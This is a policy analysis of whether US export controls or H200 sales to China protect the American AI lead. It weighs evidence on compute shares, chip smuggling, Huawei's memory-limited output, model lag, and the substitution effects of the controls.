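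## Whether withholding or selling chips protects the American lead

Supporters of the controls and supporters of sales both have evidence for their views, partly because the size of the American lead depends on what is measured. China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best models are only months behind the best American ones.

### How the computing power is divided

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total processing speed. An H200 counts as one because it differs from the H100 only in its memory.

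Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* measures computing power by owner and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from the same ownership data by measuring electrical power instead of speed. That method overstates China's share of computing power, because less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work.

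Smuggling explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total and a third of China's. It combines two methods. The first counted chips in indictments and press investigations, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales and gave about 700,000. The combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was 452,000.

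Trade statistics also support this. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through other ports.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The $12.58 billion of cloud business that SemiAnalysis counted as delayed or canceled after the November 2026 rule allows a rough guess at their number. Renting a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $41 an hour in late 2025, or about $45,000 per chip per year. If the contracts were for three years and covered only B300 rentals at that price, they represented about 93,000 chips, equivalent to some 210,000 H100s. That is about a third of the estimate for smuggled chips, though some of the business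 may not have involved Chinese customers.

The controls also account for only part of the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alibaba might have spent more if it could have bought better chips, but China would probably have trailed in computing power even without the controls.

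### Huawei's output

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. The figure is at most 6% across Epoch's uncertainty range.

Epoch built this estimate from the memory available for each type of chip:

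| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American controls on it took effect. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also expected Huawei to fall further behind, from 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

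Huawei's other problem is yield, the share of chips that work. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect, and a simple model of this is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × area)

If 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimeters work, the same defect rate would leave only about 12% of 800-square-millimeter AI chips working. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two pieces of about 665 square millimeters, and 18% of such pieces would work at that defect rate. Its 2026 chip uses two pieces of about 400 square millimeters, of which 35% would work. Huawei's actual yields may be quite different, but the calculation shows why it would accept a smaller chip.

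The consulting firm Futurum is more optimistic about China's memory makers. Its *Escape Velocity* puts them one generation behind in HBM, because CXMT is shipping the type in 2026 that SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. But CXMT could master the technology and still make too little HBM. Epoch also tested an optimistic case in which China's HBM wafer production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Even then, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

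### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese models lag American ones by much less than these figures suggest. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to 10 for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*.

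In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of web-design coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, so its scores on them may overstate its ability. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

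Even a lag of eight months is shorter than the difference in computing power would predict. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). At that rate, the American advantage of about seven to one is worth:

log(7.2) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.2 years, or about 15 months

Chinese developers have made up the difference partly through efficiency. They may also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of this in 2026, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said it wasn't the only explanation for the narrowing gap. If efficiency explains most of the catching up, withholding chips achieves less than its supporters hope. If distillation does, Chinese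 developers can follow closely but will struggle to take the lead, and American companies could slow them by guarding access to their models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites the export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons the gap could widen to nine months.

Chinese developers complain of shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. A similar admission appeared in state media in 2025. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites a *People's Daily* interview acknowledging that the Nvidia chip then on sale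 in China couldn't meet the training needs of the largest models.

Benchmarks don't measure much of the harm that Lin described. The Carnegie Endowment points out that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. A Chinese company can therefore release a good model while running fewer experiments and serving fewer customers.

### What H200 sales would add

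*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, which favors the controls, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if the United States sold China no chips and none were smuggled in. The higher figure assumes that American developers make full use of faster, less precise arithmetic that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support and the H200 doesn't. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending mainly on how many chips China bought.

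BIS's January rule limited sales of H200s to China. In March 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that the limit allowed up to a million of them, about four times China's own output for the year. Sales at that level would give China five times as much new computing power as it would otherwise have, and would reduce the American advantage from 21–49 times to about 4–10 times.

Other groups also expected a large effect. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, thought the rule allowed almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice China's expected production. IAPS, another think tank, estimated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by over 250%. These comparisons imply that China would make fewer than 450,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, about half of what Epoch later estimated for Huawei alone. The Institute for Progress based its forecast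 on China's capacity to make advanced chips and HBM, while Epoch also counted stockpiles and slower memory.

The table repeats the calculation with Epoch's figures. It assumes that 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 16.6 million H100-equivalents, goes to the United States, and that China gets only Huawei's chips and H200s. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips from other companies.

| H200s sold to China | US advantage if the chips come from stock | US advantage if Nvidia makes new ones |
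|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 18.8 times | 18.8 times |
| 120,000 | 16.6 times | 16.4 times |
| 1 million | 8.8 times | 7.9 times |
| 2 million | 5.8 times | 4.6 times |

The last column is lower because new H200s use scarce memory that could go into better chips. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM and a Blackwell B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would make 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H200, so every H200 made for China deprives other buyers of 0.75 × 2.25 ≈ 1.7 H100-equivalents. Selling H200s from stock takes much less computing power from other buyers, because Nvidia had 700,000 in late 2025 that few customers seemed to want at the going price.

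Actual sales have probably not exceeded the 120,000 chips in the table. Nvidia sold less than $3.3 billion of Hopper chips to China in the six months to October 2026, and Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 for an H200. Sales on that scale barely change the balance, but selling a million chips would halve the American advantage, so the number sold matters far more than whether Washington permits sales at all.

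It also matters who gets the chips. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much capacity as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, had in March 2026. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's current capacity, according to Epoch AI.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* objects that the current rules don't protect America's relative advantage. The House committee on China proposed limiting China to 10% of US computing power, which would protect it. But by Epoch's customs-based figures, China already has about 14%, so that limit would leave no room for H200 sales.

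### Whether the controls speed up Chinese substitution

Huawei now seems to be selling every chip it can make, so an H200 sold to China would add to Chinese computing power without replacing a Huawei chip. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, with over twice the combined computing power of all the chips Huawei was expected to make that year. Beijing also reserves some work for domestic chips, regardless of which chips Washington allows companies to export.

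Huang's argument about software is stronger. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI also thinks the controls could help Huawei's software improve by pushing more work onto its chips. Allowing Nvidia's sales could slow that improvement even if Huawei sold as many chips as before.

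Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. But much of the Chinese effort began before the October 2022 controls. Beijing's 2014 chip plan had a $26.1 billion state fund and aimed for China to lead the world in every part of the industry by 2030, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. A 2015 industrial plan aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025, but China is behind schedule. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has since described a network of more than 2,000 companies working toward over 70% by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips before 2020, the year it lost most of its access to TSMC under earlier American restrictions.

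State funding grew faster afterwards. The second round of the national chip fund, in 2019, was worth about $29 billion, and the third, in 2024, about $47 billion. Some of that increase is probably a response to the controls, though a larger industry also needs more money.

The evidence from Chinese toolmakers is mixed. Revenue at Naura, the largest, grew about 54% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 43% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to its annual reports. Fast percentage growth is harder to sustain as a company gets bigger, so the controls may still have helped, but they didn't start the growth. The sudden rise in China's share of wafer-polishing tools after 2022 more strongly suggests that the controls helped. Quarterly revenue at the Chinese memory maker CXMT rose about 20-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, according to Futurum. Revenue at Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker, rose more than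 fourfold over the same period, so a worldwide boom explains part of CXMT's growth.

The clearest effect of the controls is on customers. By Huang's account, Nvidia still had 95% of the Chinese market around 2021. Chinese AI developers had little reason to use worse hardware until they could no longer rely on American supplies.

Banning Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's, while restricting lithography machines and HBM limits how many Huawei can make. If Washington banned the chips but let China buy chipmaking tools, Huawei would have both customers and the means to supply them. Chinese companies are also investing in tools the controls don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for stacking chips, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei hopes stacking will make up for its lack of advanced lithography, but doesn't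 plan to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030.

### American research spending

Company accounts provide little support for the argument that losing Chinese revenue leaves American research short of money. The figures below come from annual reports for the fiscal years closest to 2022 and 2025.

| Company | Research spending, 2022 | Research spending, 2025 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
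| Nvidia | $7.3 billion | $18.5 billion | 152% |
| Applied Materials | $2.8 billion | $3.6 billion | 29% |
| Lam Research | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion | 31% |
| ASML | €3.3 billion | €4.7 billion | 45% |

American prices rose about 10% over the same period, so all three American companies increased their research spending in real terms. The toolmakers' figures are a weak test, because their sales to China rose for much of that time.

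Nvidia's figures are more useful, since it lost most of its Chinese trade in AI chips during 2025. Its research spending grew, but its revenue grew faster, so research fell from about 27% of revenue to 9%. A company in that position is more likely to be short of engineers or good projects than of money. The argument that losing Chinese sales leaves less money for research may still hold for AMD, or for the whole industry in a slump.

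### What should change an official's mind

The case for withholding chips would weaken if Huawei lost customers when American chips were available. The signs would be unsold Ascend chips, or Chinese factories delaying expansion, in the year after a large delivery of H200s. The 2026 deliveries didn't test this because they were too small and Beijing rationed them too tightly. The case would also weaken if Chinese models kept pace however few chips their developers had, since the controls would then impose costs without preserving much of a lead.

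So far, the evidence on supply favors withholding chips. Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, so large American sales would give China more computing power now, and it's uncertain whether they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology later. Officials who favor sales should reconsider if Huawei keeps selling everything it can make while Chinese companies with many H200s catch up faster than those without them.

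That could change around the end of the decade. If China's memory makers expand as planned and Huawei has chips to spare, an American sale would be more likely to replace a Huawei chip than to add to China's total. Huawei's output as a share of Chinese demand is therefore the most useful figure to watch. In 2026, memory supply limits that output far more than competition from Nvidia does.
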